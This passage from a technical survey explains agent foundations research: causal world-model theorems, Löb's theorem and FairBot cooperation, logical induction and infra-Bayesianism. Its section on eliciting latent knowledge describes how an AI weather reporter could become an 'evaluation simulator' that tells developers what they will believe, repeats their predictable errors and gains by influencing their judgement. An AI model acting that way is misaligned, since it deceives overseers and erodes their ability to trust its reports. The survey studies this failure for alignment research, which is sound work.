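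For longer chains of causes, the proof starts next to the utility and works backwards. At each step it holds other variables fixed so that only one probability is unknown.

Real agents aren't optimal. An agent's *regret* is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible. If the camera's regret can be as high as 0.06, the camera might change exposure when L is anywhere between about 0.31 and 0.35, so the investigator's estimate of p could be anywhere from about 0.18 to 0.22. Doubling the regret roughly doubles the error. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the worst error in any recovered probability grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Weak arrows may go undetected. For example, if moving the switch changed p by only one percentage point, this investigator would probably miss the effect.

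They also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with small regret. In simulations, they recover causal models from agents' policies in randomly generated environments with two hidden variables.

The paths show none of this. The camera's diagram has no information links, so the response incentive test returns "no" for both the switch and the lamp. Yet a camera that copes with every shift must have learned how the switch affects the lamp. A modeller can add the shift as a node that the camera observes. The value of information test will then show that observing the shift may be useful, which is a much weaker finding than a list of what the camera has to know.

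The theorem may also help people who don't know which arrows to draw, since they could question a capable agent instead. The investigator only had to describe changes in the room to the camera and watch its exposure setting, without touching the room herself. But she needed to know the utility function and the list of variables, and she had to trust the camera to do well under changes that nobody had tried. Few real systems could earn that trust for *every* local intervention. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts would still reveal part of the causal model.

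### New goals in the same environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goals. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The probabilities of moving between states under each action never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and then the living room, or the same rooms in the opposite order, before returning to its charger. A goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

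Let P be the probability that a certain action takes the environment from one given state to another. From the agent's policy alone, one can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and the goal depth n is 101, the error is at most about 0.07. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate has the same guarantee when n is 901. So even an agent that usually fails must have learned an accurate model if it maintains that success rate on long enough tasks. For nearly optimal agents with deep goals, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.

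The proof again works by finding a switching point. Suppose a robot will push a sticky door ten times, and each push opens it with probability 0.7. The robot's first move commits it to one of two goals: that the door opens at most r times, or that it opens more than r times. It should choose the more likely goal, so as r rises, it switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches the median number of openings, which is 7. Someone who sees it switch at 7 can infer that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred pushes, the switch comes at 70, which narrows the range to between about 0.694 and 0.704.

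The result does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. To open the door in one push, the robot needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such goals puts no useful limits on the probabilities.

The experiments also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals, so the worst-case guarantee no longer applied. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

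One restriction in *General agents contain world models* is that the agent sees the whole state of its environment. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses the case where part of the state is hidden.

Handling new goals takes less causal knowledge than handling changed environments. Suppose a switch and a lamp always change together, and the agent's actions affect neither. The agent can pursue every goal optimally without knowing which one controls the other, but it would need to know that to cope if somebody interfered with the switch.

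Knowing how to read paths helps little with the 2025 theorem, because it doesn't use an influence diagram. Its statement uses Markov processes and a little temporal logic, a notation for goals such as "eventually reach the kitchen". Its proof relies on the binomial distribution.

### Honesty when the feedback is perfect

An agent may have an accurate model of the world and still not report what the model implies. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the task of getting the agent to report this *eliciting latent knowledge*. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the task with causal influence diagrams and proves that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee success. It adopts the idea of an agent as a map from shifts to policies, and uses two causal models, one of the world and one of the agent's beliefs about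 it.

An answer is *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it gives the most probable value under the agent's own model, given what the agent has observed.

The main example is an AI weather reporter that reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but neither the reporter nor its developers observe it directly. The diagram has arrows from sunshine to the measurements but none from sunshine to the utility, because the developers can't base a reward on what they can't observe. If the measurements make sunshine 80% likely on a day that is actually cloudy, "sunny" is an honest answer but not a truthful one.

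The two notions coincide when the observations determine the answer and the agent is capable enough. The proof uses the 2024 theorem. An agent with small enough regret has a nearly correct model, so it gives the true answer a probability above one half, and its best guess is right. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to train honesty, at least on questions the developers can check.

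A problem arises when conditions change after training. To extend the paper's example, suppose the developers use a roof camera to judge whether it is sunny, and the camera never misleads them during training. Later, snow covers the lens on a sunny day, and they conclude that it is cloudy. The reporter has information about the snow, and its measurements establish with certainty that the sun is out.

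One reporter gives its best guess about the sunshine, while another gives its best guess about what the developers will conclude. Friedl and colleagues call the second an *evaluation simulator*.

| | During training | Sunny day, snow on the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' judgement | always correct | "cloudy" |
| Honest reporter's answer | matches the judgement | "sunny" |
| Evaluation simulator's answer | matches the judgement | "cloudy" |

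Both reporters get the highest possible score throughout training. A training method that uses only behaviour therefore has no basis for selecting the honest one, and training on more days when the lens is clear won't help. The general proof has the same form. It shows that two utilities, one for matching the truth and one for matching the evaluator, have the same optimal policies under every training condition. It then needs only one condition outside training in which the evaluator is wrong.

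Imperfect feedback can be worse. If the developers make mistakes during training that the reporter can learn to predict, the reporter scores higher by repeating those mistakes than by giving its own best guess, so every agent that is optimal in training is dishonest. Mistakes that look like random noise to the reporter don't necessarily have this effect.

The word "impossibility" in the title overstates the theorem. The theorem assumes that the training method is *indifferent* between agents that are optimal in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. The conclusion that it *may* produce an evaluation simulator largely follows from that assumption, and the theorem doesn't estimate how likely this is. A method that scores agents only on their behaviour could still produce honest ones far more often, perhaps because honesty is simpler to learn, or it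 could just as well favour simulators. The theorem shows that methods with no such preference can't be guaranteed to avoid simulators, which matters to anyone who hoped that perfect feedback would be enough.

The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the agent, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability research to provide feedback. Their framework assumes that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside the harder case where the agent's concepts don't match ours.

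We can apply the path tests by drawing a diagram for each reporter. The honest reporter's utility depends on its answer and the sunshine, while the simulator's utility depends on its answer and the developers' judgement, which the sunshine affects. Both diagrams admit a response incentive on sunshine, so that test doesn't distinguish the reporters. The value of control test does, because the simulator could gain by controlling the developers' judgement, for example by making it easier to predict, while the honest reporter has nothing to gain from that. But to use this difference, we would first have to know which diagram describes the trained reporter, which is the original problem.

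The impossibility proof isn't difficult. It takes about a page once the definitions are in place and uses no advanced mathematics. The result about predictable mistakes is harder to check in full because it depends on the 2024 theorem.

### Decisions that repeat

An ordinary influence diagram needs new nodes for every time step, which is awkward for an agent that makes the same kind of decision every day. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) instead defines one block of the diagram and repeats it. It also adds explicit limits on what the agent may choose, inputs without fixed probabilities, and a discount variable that sets the weight of future utility.

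The first example is a consumer who lives for two periods and can't spend more than the money available. Savings are the only link between the periods. In the second period the consumer should spend everything that is left, so only the first period's spending remains to be chosen. Splitting a model at such links can greatly reduce the computation needed to solve large problems.

Benthall and Lujan claim that their processes can express strictly more than POMDPs, the standard models of repeated decisions with a partly hidden state. The agent in a POMDP is assumed to update its beliefs rationally. Their framework can instead model how the agent forms memories, including the costs and limits of doing so. That would help in modelling agents whose limited abilities keep them from the ideal optimum. So far the framework covers only a single agent, and its intended uses are mainly in economics and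 the design of computing systems. Someone who can only read paths could follow the diagrams, but using the framework requires writing equations and constraints, then solving for the best decisions, usually by working backwards from the end.

### How far path reading goes

For the newer research, the path tests mostly help readers begin to understand the diagrams. Someone who knows only these tests could choose the arrow that a path-specific objective should ignore and check whether the 2024 theorem's condition on indirect effects holds. But they couldn't compute the path-specific score, work out how accurate an agent's model must be, or establish which kind of reporter a training run had produced.

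These papers are among the furthest from the original tests, so they make the gap look wider than it is across the field. The recent work on value of information with several decisions still aims for a test that anyone could apply, even if its proofs are long.

There seems to be a trade-off, but it is larger for some results than for others. Someone who has learned only to read paths mostly lacks concepts that have been part of the full model from the start of the subject: expected utility, interventions, and policies that change when the numbers change. The camera and weather examples need little beyond these and some algebra, so a newcomer who learned the definitions along with the tests could follow the main argument of both. The full proof of the 2024 theorem requires more, including an argument about polynomials to show that the exceptional models are vanishingly rare.

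## Logic-based agent foundations: what a newcomer must learn

Logic-based agent foundations studies the reasoning that influence diagrams assume without modeling, usually in agents that act on what they can prove. Such an agent may have to prove things about its own choices, a successor it will build, or another agent that is also proving things about it.

Much of this work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose papers often cite Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. As MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains, the theorem illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

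### The ladder up to Löb's theorem

A newcomer has to learn several things before the theorem makes sense, and each depends on the one before.

*First-order logic* is a formal language with symbols for "and", "not", "if", "for every" and "there exists". A proof in this language is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it.

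*Peano Arithmetic* (PA) adds axioms for the whole numbers, covering counting, addition, multiplication and induction. These are enough to describe how any computer program runs, step by step. If a program halts and prints 7, PA can prove that it does.

*Gödel coding* turns sentences into numbers. If 1 stands for the symbol "0" and 2 stands for "=", then "0=0" becomes 121. A whole proof gets a number too, so "this is a valid proof" becomes a statement about numbers, which PA can express.

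The *provability predicate* uses this coding. For any sentence φ, the sentence □φ states that some number codes a PA proof of φ. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, separates two claims that beginners can easily confuse. "PA proves φ" is our own statement about PA, while □φ is a sentence of arithmetic that can appear inside PA's proofs. Three rules connect them:

- If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
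- PA proves that if □(if A then B) and □A, then □B.
- PA proves that if □A, then □□A.

The three rules do not include "if □A, then A". People who trust PA believe this, but PA can't prove it in general. The best-known case is when A is "0=1". *Gödel's second theorem* says that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which means it cannot prove that "0=1" has no proof.

*Löb's theorem* covers every other case. PA can prove "if φ is provable, then φ", meaning that its proofs of φ can be trusted, only if it can also prove φ. A discussion of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* derives Gödel's result from this in two steps. Since 0=1 is false, "0=1 is not provable" is equivalent to "if 0=1 is provable, then 0=1". If PA proved that, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0=1.

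The proof of Löb's theorem is short, but it also needs the *diagonal lemma*, which lets a sentence refer to its own code number. Suppose PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ", and let L be a sentence that states "if L is provable, then φ".

1. If L is provable, then so is "L is provable", by the third rule.
2. L and "L is provable" together yield φ, so if L is provable, φ is provable.
3. By assumption, if φ is provable, then φ. So if L is provable, then φ.
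4. Step 3 is exactly what L states, and PA can carry out the reasoning up to that point, so PA has proved L.
5. PA therefore proves "L is provable", and with step 3 this gives φ.

Each line is easy to check, although few people would have thought of L.

Löb's theorem causes trouble for agents that build successors. Suppose a robot takes an action only after proving it safe, and it is designing a cleverer robot with the same rule and the same axioms. To approve the design, the first robot would need to prove that any action the new robot proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this about a particular action only if it can already prove that action safe, so it can't rely on the new robot's cleverness.

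The first robot might be able to vouch for a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the last. Soares, in *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, attributes the obstacle to too little self-trust and warns that many attempts to add trust have made the reasoning unsound. One of the partial solutions he favours uses an endless descending sequence of sound theories.

### Two programs that read each other's code

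Löb's theorem helps in other settings. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses it to show how two programs can cooperate in a game where game theorists usually predict they won't.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns one more point whatever the other player does, so in a single round both players defect and get 1 each.

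The players are now programs that can read each other's source code. One simple program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two CliqueBots cooperate, but adding a comment to one makes both defect.

FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

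FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, even though each program's cooperation depends on a proof of the other's. Let φ be "FairBot cooperates with its copy". If a proof of φ exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, so φ will be true. PA can therefore prove "if φ is provable, then φ" from the code. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Let A be "the first cooperates" and B be "the second cooperates". If A is provable, the second program cooperates, and if B is provable, the first does. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem again shows that it is provable. Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with first proving that FairBots cooperate.

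Mutual defection would have been equally consistent with FairBot's rule, but two FairBots cooperate because they look for proofs of cooperation. CupodBot, whose name stands for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The proof is the argument above with "cooperates" replaced by "defects".

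### Filling in a table

Working out such matches with Löb's theorem takes ingenuity, but a much easier method requires only filling in a table, one row at a time, starting from row 0. A statement counts as provable in a row if it is true in every earlier row. Row 0 has no earlier rows, so every statement counts as provable there. What counts as provable in a row determines each program's move in that row.

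In row 0, it counts as provable that FairBot's copy will cooperate, so FairBot cooperates, and so does the copy. Because both cooperate in row 0, their cooperation still counts as provable in row 1, so they cooperate there too, and in every later row for the same reason.

DefectBot always defects. In row 0, its cooperation counts as provable by default, so FairBot cooperates. But DefectBot defects in row 0, so from row 1 onwards its cooperation no longer counts as provable, and FairBot defects.

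| Row | FairBot against its copy | FairBot against DefectBot | FairBot against CupodBot | CupodBot against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| 1 | cooperates | defects | defects | cooperates |
| 2 | cooperates | defects | defects | cooperates |

The program makes the move that its column settles on. Every column must settle, because a statement that stops counting as provable never counts as provable again. The reader can stop when two successive rows agree on which statements count as provable. According to Soares, a computer can find the outcome of such a match in quadratic time, so doubling the size of the problem roughly quadruples the work.

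Row 0 represents an imaginary case in which PA is inconsistent and can therefore prove anything. PA can prove exactly the results that hold in every row. In row 0, FairBot doesn't defect against DefectBot, so PA can't prove that it defects without assuming that PA is consistent.

Someone can work with these ideas for years and miss this. The post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares reasoning about rows of this kind to using truth tables. Its author had been doing such proofs for a few years, but admits in the comments to not having noticed the need for the consistency assumption until trying the match against DefectBot.

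Stopping too early is another possible mistake. FairBot wastes a point against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, so Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if two statements are provable:

- its opponent will cooperate with it, using PA;
- its opponent will defect against DefectBot, using PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent.

The extra assumption makes the second check skip row 0, so in row 1 the check has no earlier rows to examine. Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot therefore cooperates in rows 0 and 1 and defects from row 2 onwards. Someone who compared only the moves would stop after the first two rows match and wrongly conclude that PrudentBot cooperates. The stopping rule prevents this error if the table also records whether "0=1" counts as provable, because that entry changes between rows 0 and 1.

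The method applies only to *modal agents*, programs whose moves depend entirely on what is provable about how their opponents behave towards them or towards simpler modal agents. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because its move depends on the text of its opponent's code. *Modal combat*, an introduction to these games, points out that the underlying logic can determine the outcome of every match but cannot express "for every opponent".

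A programmer also can't tell from the table which program to enter. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. To get TrollBot to cooperate, a program has to let DefectBot exploit it, so no program does as well as possible against every opponent.

### When the search has to stop

If no proof exists, FairBot as described would search forever. A usable version has to stop after checking all proofs up to some length k. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for this case in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). His result implies that two copies of the limited FairBot cooperate when k is large enough.

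Levine lists how large k has to be as one of his open problems for mathematicians. As a first experiment, he suggests choosing a weak proof system and two specific programs, running the limited search, and recording the smallest k at which the programs cooperate.

Limiting the bots' searches can make an easy match hard to solve. FairBot against CupodBot takes three rows of the table to solve when both have unlimited searches. With limited searches, the same match was an open problem until *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proved the outcome.

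They also wrote their framework in Lean 4, software that checks every step of a proof. Checked theorems that depend on an unsolved question about proof lengths state that dependence. Levine reports that their system can automatically write the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. Like PyCID for influence diagrams, such software lets people use results they couldn't have derived, but they still have to describe the programs correctly.

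Programs can also avoid proofs by running each other's code and responding to what it does. With some small probability, each program acts without simulating the other, which keeps the two from simulating each other forever. Levine notes that supporters of this approach consider it "more robust, and less mind-bending" than using Löb's theorem. A newcomer who mainly wants to understand how programs can cooperate might reasonably start with this approach.

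### Putting a price on unproved sentences

FairBot only distinguishes between having a proof and not having one. In Soares's example of what this leaves out, a ball drops into a box containing an elaborate machine and will come out of one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly how the machine works but not have time to calculate which chute. Standard probability theory doesn't cover this kind of uncertainty, because it assumes that people know all the consequences of what they know.

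*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses the problem with an imaginary stock market in sentences. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. Prices change from day to day as a slow process proves more theorems. The market is a *logical inductor* if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money. Polynomial time means that the strategy's computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

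For example, consider the claims that the thousandth decimal digit of π is 7, that the ten-thousandth is 7, and so on. Suppose that 7 appears a tenth of the time and that no fast method predicts these digits. If shares that pay $1 when their claim is true kept selling for 5 cents, a trader could buy one in every claim and make an average of about 5 cents on each, so the total profit would grow without limit. In a logical inductor, the prices therefore have to approach 10 cents, even for digits that nobody has computed yet.

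Garrabrant and colleagues proved many consequences of this one requirement. A logical inductor learns patterns among mathematical statements, often long before it could check the statements themselves. It also comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference. The shorter *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) adds that a logical inductor strongly trusts its own reasoning process.

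The 2016 paper is more than a hundred pages long, and much of it is proofs. To show that a logical inductor exists, Garrabrant and colleagues combine all the fast strategies into one trader, limiting how much each strategy can lose. They then use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, to find prices at which this trader can't make a significant profit. A reader therefore needs some topology and a lot of computability theory, as well as logic and probability.

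A newcomer can learn the list of consequences without the proofs, but has no equivalent of the table for working out the price of a particular sentence on a particular day. Most of the guarantees concern the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use in practice.

Logical induction also changed what newcomers were told to study. According to a comment on *Löb's theorem*, the theorem's obstacle to self-trust was a major focus at MIRI and a common prerequisite in study guides from about 2011 to 2016, but was much less important after that.

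### What the reading lists ask for

Soares wrote his guide for people who wanted to join this research. For the basics, he recommends 18 chapters on set theory, four on computability and logic, and five on probability. Studying FairBot and similar agents also requires provability logic, for which he suggests five chapters of a textbook, or nine for enthusiasts. Studying agents that build successors requires more first-order logic and a series of papers, some of which he admits don't explain their motivation well.

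Other topics were much quicker to learn. Soares thought a paper or two would bring a reader up to date on corrigibility, the study of agents that accept correction.

These recommendations are old. According to a notice added in 2019, the guide had changed little since 2015, and another notice from 2022 directs newcomers elsewhere. The 2019 notice quotes Scott Garrabrant, who tells people asking what mathematics to study either to take the introductory class in every subfield or to learn enough to understand all the fixed-point theorems. He considers these answers very similar because fixed-point theorems appear throughout mathematics.

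Reaching Löb's theorem takes fewer steps than either answer suggests. *Provability Logic* (Church, 2019) covers first-order languages, proofs and Peano Arithmetic in its first five pages and starts on computability on the sixth. But notes this fast-paced are written for readers used to university mathematics. Levine (2026) has similar readers in mind when he calls his open problems accessible to a working mathematician with no experience of AI safety.

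People still disagree about whether agent foundations as a whole has produced testable claims about real AI systems. Critics argue that it has never connected its idealised models to existing systems. One researcher replied by citing a successful prediction that language models would be fairly good at predicting data from a theoretical "universal distribution" without extra training. But this idea comes from the theory of ideal prediction, so it doesn't test Löb's theorem or anything built on it. Another researcher rejected the criticism but conceded that the field isn't yet cohesive and its existing work isn't easy to understand.

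MIRI's defence of using logic is more modest. In comments that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2016, a MIRI researcher wrote that the systems in question needn't resemble theorem provers any more closely than humans do. If so, the proofs are a simplified setting for studying self-reference, and we shouldn't expect to predict a language model's behaviour from them.

### What the proofs add, and what they cost

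An influence diagram can't easily represent FairBot playing its copy, because the arrows would form a loop if each program's move depended on the other's. A modeller can avoid the loop by drawing arrows from the two source codes to both moves, but would then have to specify, in the functions behind those arrows, what two FairBots do when they meet. Working that out requires Löb's theorem.

The diagrams also let us set a decision to any value without changing anything upstream. If we force one FairBot to defect, the other's move stays the same in the diagram. But both moves result from the same calculation, and it isn't clear what it would mean for that calculation to come out differently in only one place. Soares describes this as an unsolved problem even for someone with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of the situation.

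Applying a known result is about as easy with the table as with the path tests. The table gives a more definite answer than a "yes" from a path test, because it shows what two particular programs will do. But it works for a much narrower class of systems.

The logical approach looks weakest at modelling. FairBot fits on one line because its inventors chose a rule simple enough to write that way. The designers of a recommender know at least some of the arrows in its causal diagram, but they couldn't write its behaviour as a formula about what is provable. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial and that the computations might be intractably long. They claim to have shown only that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

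Even within the theory, it can be hard to tell whether a model is new. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* presents what seems to be a different kind of FairBot, whose cooperation is easier to prove. This bot "was just the original FairBot", according to the title of a follow-up post from July 2026.

A newcomer must learn more before proving results here than in incentive analysis, even though the proofs can be shorter. Once someone knows Löb's theorem, the proof that FairBots cooperate takes a few lines, while the completeness proof for single-decision diagrams takes about two pages. But the two-page proof uses d-separation and elementary probability, which someone who applies the path tests has already met. Filling in the table teaches almost none of the logic behind Löb's theorem, so a reader who can predict every match in this section would still have to learn most of that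 logic to prove something new.

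## Infra-Bayesianism: what a newcomer must learn

An ordinary Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis on a list of hypotheses about its environment, then updates the probabilities as evidence arrives. The usual proofs that it will learn to act well assume that one of the hypotheses is exactly true. Infra-Bayesianism is meant for environments that match none of the learner's hypotheses. Most of its ideas come from Vanessa Kosoy. Alexander Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, worked out many of the details in a series of posts that began in 2020.

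*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) uses coin flips to show what can go wrong. The learner assumes that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, and predicts the next flip from the proportion of heads so far. If heads and tails actually alternate, its estimate settles near one half, which misses the pattern but does little harm. The errors are worse if the coin shows one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, doubling the length of each run. However many flips it has seen, the learner ends each long run giving a probability of about two-thirds to the side that has just come up, and the next run consists entirely of the other side.

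Learners in the real world can expect to face environments that none of their hypotheses describe, because the world contains things at least as complicated as they are, including other learners. Kosoy (2023) points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that if Alice tried to simulate Bob simulating Alice, she would never finish.

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can therefore be incomplete. For example, a hypothesis might fix every second flip as heads and leave the others entirely open.

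### Betting with a range of probabilities

Suppose a gambler knows only that the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn is between 0.4 and 0.7, and that all the other balls are black. A bet pays 1 if the chosen colour comes up and nothing otherwise. At worst, a bet on red is worth 0.4 and a bet on black is worth 0.3.

The gambler gets the best guaranteed chance of winning by tossing a fair coin to choose the colour. If the chance of red is p, this wins with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 0.5 whatever p is.

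A Bayesian who considered every value in the range equally likely would bet on red and expect to win with probability 0.55. That bet would win more often than the coin toss if p were 0.7 and less often if p were 0.4. A gambler who chooses the coin toss for its guarantee therefore gives up a better chance of winning when p is high.

A range like this is a simple *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that contains its end points and every mixture of its members. *Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option with the highest worst-case expected utility. Neither idea is new or specific to AI, and a newcomer only needs to know how to take averages to use them here.

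The coin toss helps the gambler only if it stays secret. If an opponent could set the urn's contents after seeing how the coin landed, the gambler would win with probability 0.4 half the time and 0.3 the other half, for an average of 0.35. This is one reason Diffractor, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, considers only agents that don't randomise. An agent that wants to use a coin has to treat it as part of the environment, where it might be biased or somebody might be watching it.

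Gelb uses a betting game to argue that a range can protect an agent where a single distribution can't. Omega, an excellent predictor, asks the player one of two independent yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance that the answer is yes. The player wins $1.10 for a right answer, loses $1 for a wrong one, and may decline to play.

Bob, a Bayesian, uses a single distribution in which his answer has no influence on which question Omega asks. Whatever the question, either yes or no must then look at least 50% likely, so one of the two bets always seems worth at least 5 cents. But Omega foresees Bob's answers and asks a question he will get wrong whenever it can. Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per game on average.

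Ingrid's credal set includes every way Omega might choose the question. Whichever answers she plans to give, she loses 47.5 cents under some distribution in the set, so she declines.

### Keeping to the plan

The difficulties start when the agent learns something partway through. If it updated its set of distributions in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to each one separately, it could abandon a plan that it had good reason to make.

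In Diffractor's example, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has no probability for which:

- In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it says. On heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

The agent plans to say "tails" on tails, because that helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. The table compares its two options for heads.

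| | Answer on heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning before the flip | "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| After seeing heads, with separate updates | "heads" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | "tails" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Before the flip, the best plan is to say "tails" every time. After heads comes up, the agent is indifferent, because either answer could earn nothing. If it breaks the tie by saying "heads", it halves its original guarantee.

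The separate updates discard what the agent would have earned if the coin had landed tails, which contributes 0.5 to the expected payoff in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Kosoy and Appel fix this by keeping these amounts as constants. After seeing heads, the agent still gives the heads branch its original weight of one half and adds the constant for each environment. Saying "heads" is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. These match the planning values, so saying "tails" is the better choice, as it was before the flip.

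Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a compact version for finite problems. An *a-measure* is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a weight and b is a constant. Its value for a utility function f is

λE[f] + b,

with the average taken under μ. The agent uses the lowest such value in its set. When it observes something, it keeps only the part of λμ that fits the observation and adds to b the expected utility of everything it has ruled out.

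The last step rescales the whole set together, so that a utility of 0 in every history has worst-case value 0 and a utility of 1 in every history has worst-case value 1. In the coin example, this subtracts 0.25 from every value and doubles the result. The worst cases become 0 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the choice doesn't change.

If the set contains a single distribution, this procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. A Bayesian can update without a utility function, but in general this procedure needs one, because the constant b depends on the utility function and on what the agent would have done in the branches that didn't happen.

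One can also doubt whether an agent that has seen heads should still care about tails. The repair gives designers an update rule for agents meant to carry out the plan that looked best in advance, but it doesn't prove that they should still care about tails.

### Why convexity, duality and topology come in

Different sets can lead to identical choices. If the gambler learned that the chance of red was either 0.4 or 0.7, with nothing in between, the worst case of every bet would stay the same. Adding the values in between makes the set *convex* without changing any decision, so the theory can use the convex set for both situations.

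The constants create more duplicates, because an a-measure that always gives a higher value than another member of the set is never the worst case. Much of the early theory consists of finding a standard form and proving that any two distinct sets in that form lead to different choices in some decision.

*Duality* lets us recover the set from the values. If we know only that red is worth at least 0.4 and black at least 0.3, we can work out that the chance of red is between 0.4 and 0.7. In general, a suitable set determines the worst-case value of every utility function and can be recovered from those values, so proofs can use whichever description is easier. Recovering the set takes one line of arithmetic for an urn, but for sets of measures over infinite histories it requires functional analysis, which extends geometry to spaces with infinitely many dimensions.

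A newcomer needs *topology* to prove that a worst case exists. If the chance of red could be anything above 0.4 but not 0.4 itself, every allowed value would have a worse one below it. Including 0.4 fixes this for the urn. An agent that acts forever has infinitely many possible histories and policies, so proving that it has a worst environment and a best policy requires defining when two histories or policies are close.

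### Regret and a theorem about learning

Infra-Bayesians measure an agent's regret as its average shortfall from what it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis, not from the best possible result. A hypothesis counts as true here if the environment always stays within the range the hypothesis allows, so several can be true at once.

Suppose the gambler plays repeatedly, and an opponent can adjust the urn before each draw. One hypothesis is that the chance of red stays between 0.4 and 0.7, and another is that it stays between 0.6 and 0.9. Someone who knew the second was true could bet on red every time and guarantee an average of 600 wins in 1,000 rounds. A learner that averages 570 wins has a regret of 30. If the chance is always 0.65, both hypotheses are true, and the learner's regret is measured against each. To keep regret low under both, the learner has to approach 0.6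 wins per round, the better of the two guarantees.

A class of hypotheses is *learnable* if a single learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whichever hypothesis is true. Some very small classes aren't learnable. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives an example with two environments. In one, taking action A first leads to a good state forever and taking B first leads to a bad one forever. In the other, they are swapped. The learner has to choose before it has any evidence, and it can't undo a wrong choice.

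Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, prove a positive result. Their learner plays a *linear robust bandit* for T rounds, where it knows T and the rules of the game but not which hypothesis is true:

- In each round it picks an option x from a ball in some finite-dimensional space, sees an outcome y in another ball, and receives the reward a·x + b·y, where a and b are known.
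- A hypothesis is a fixed number of linear equations, Cm + Bx + d = 0. An adversary may draw y from any distribution whose mean m lies in the outcome ball and satisfies the equations for the chosen x.
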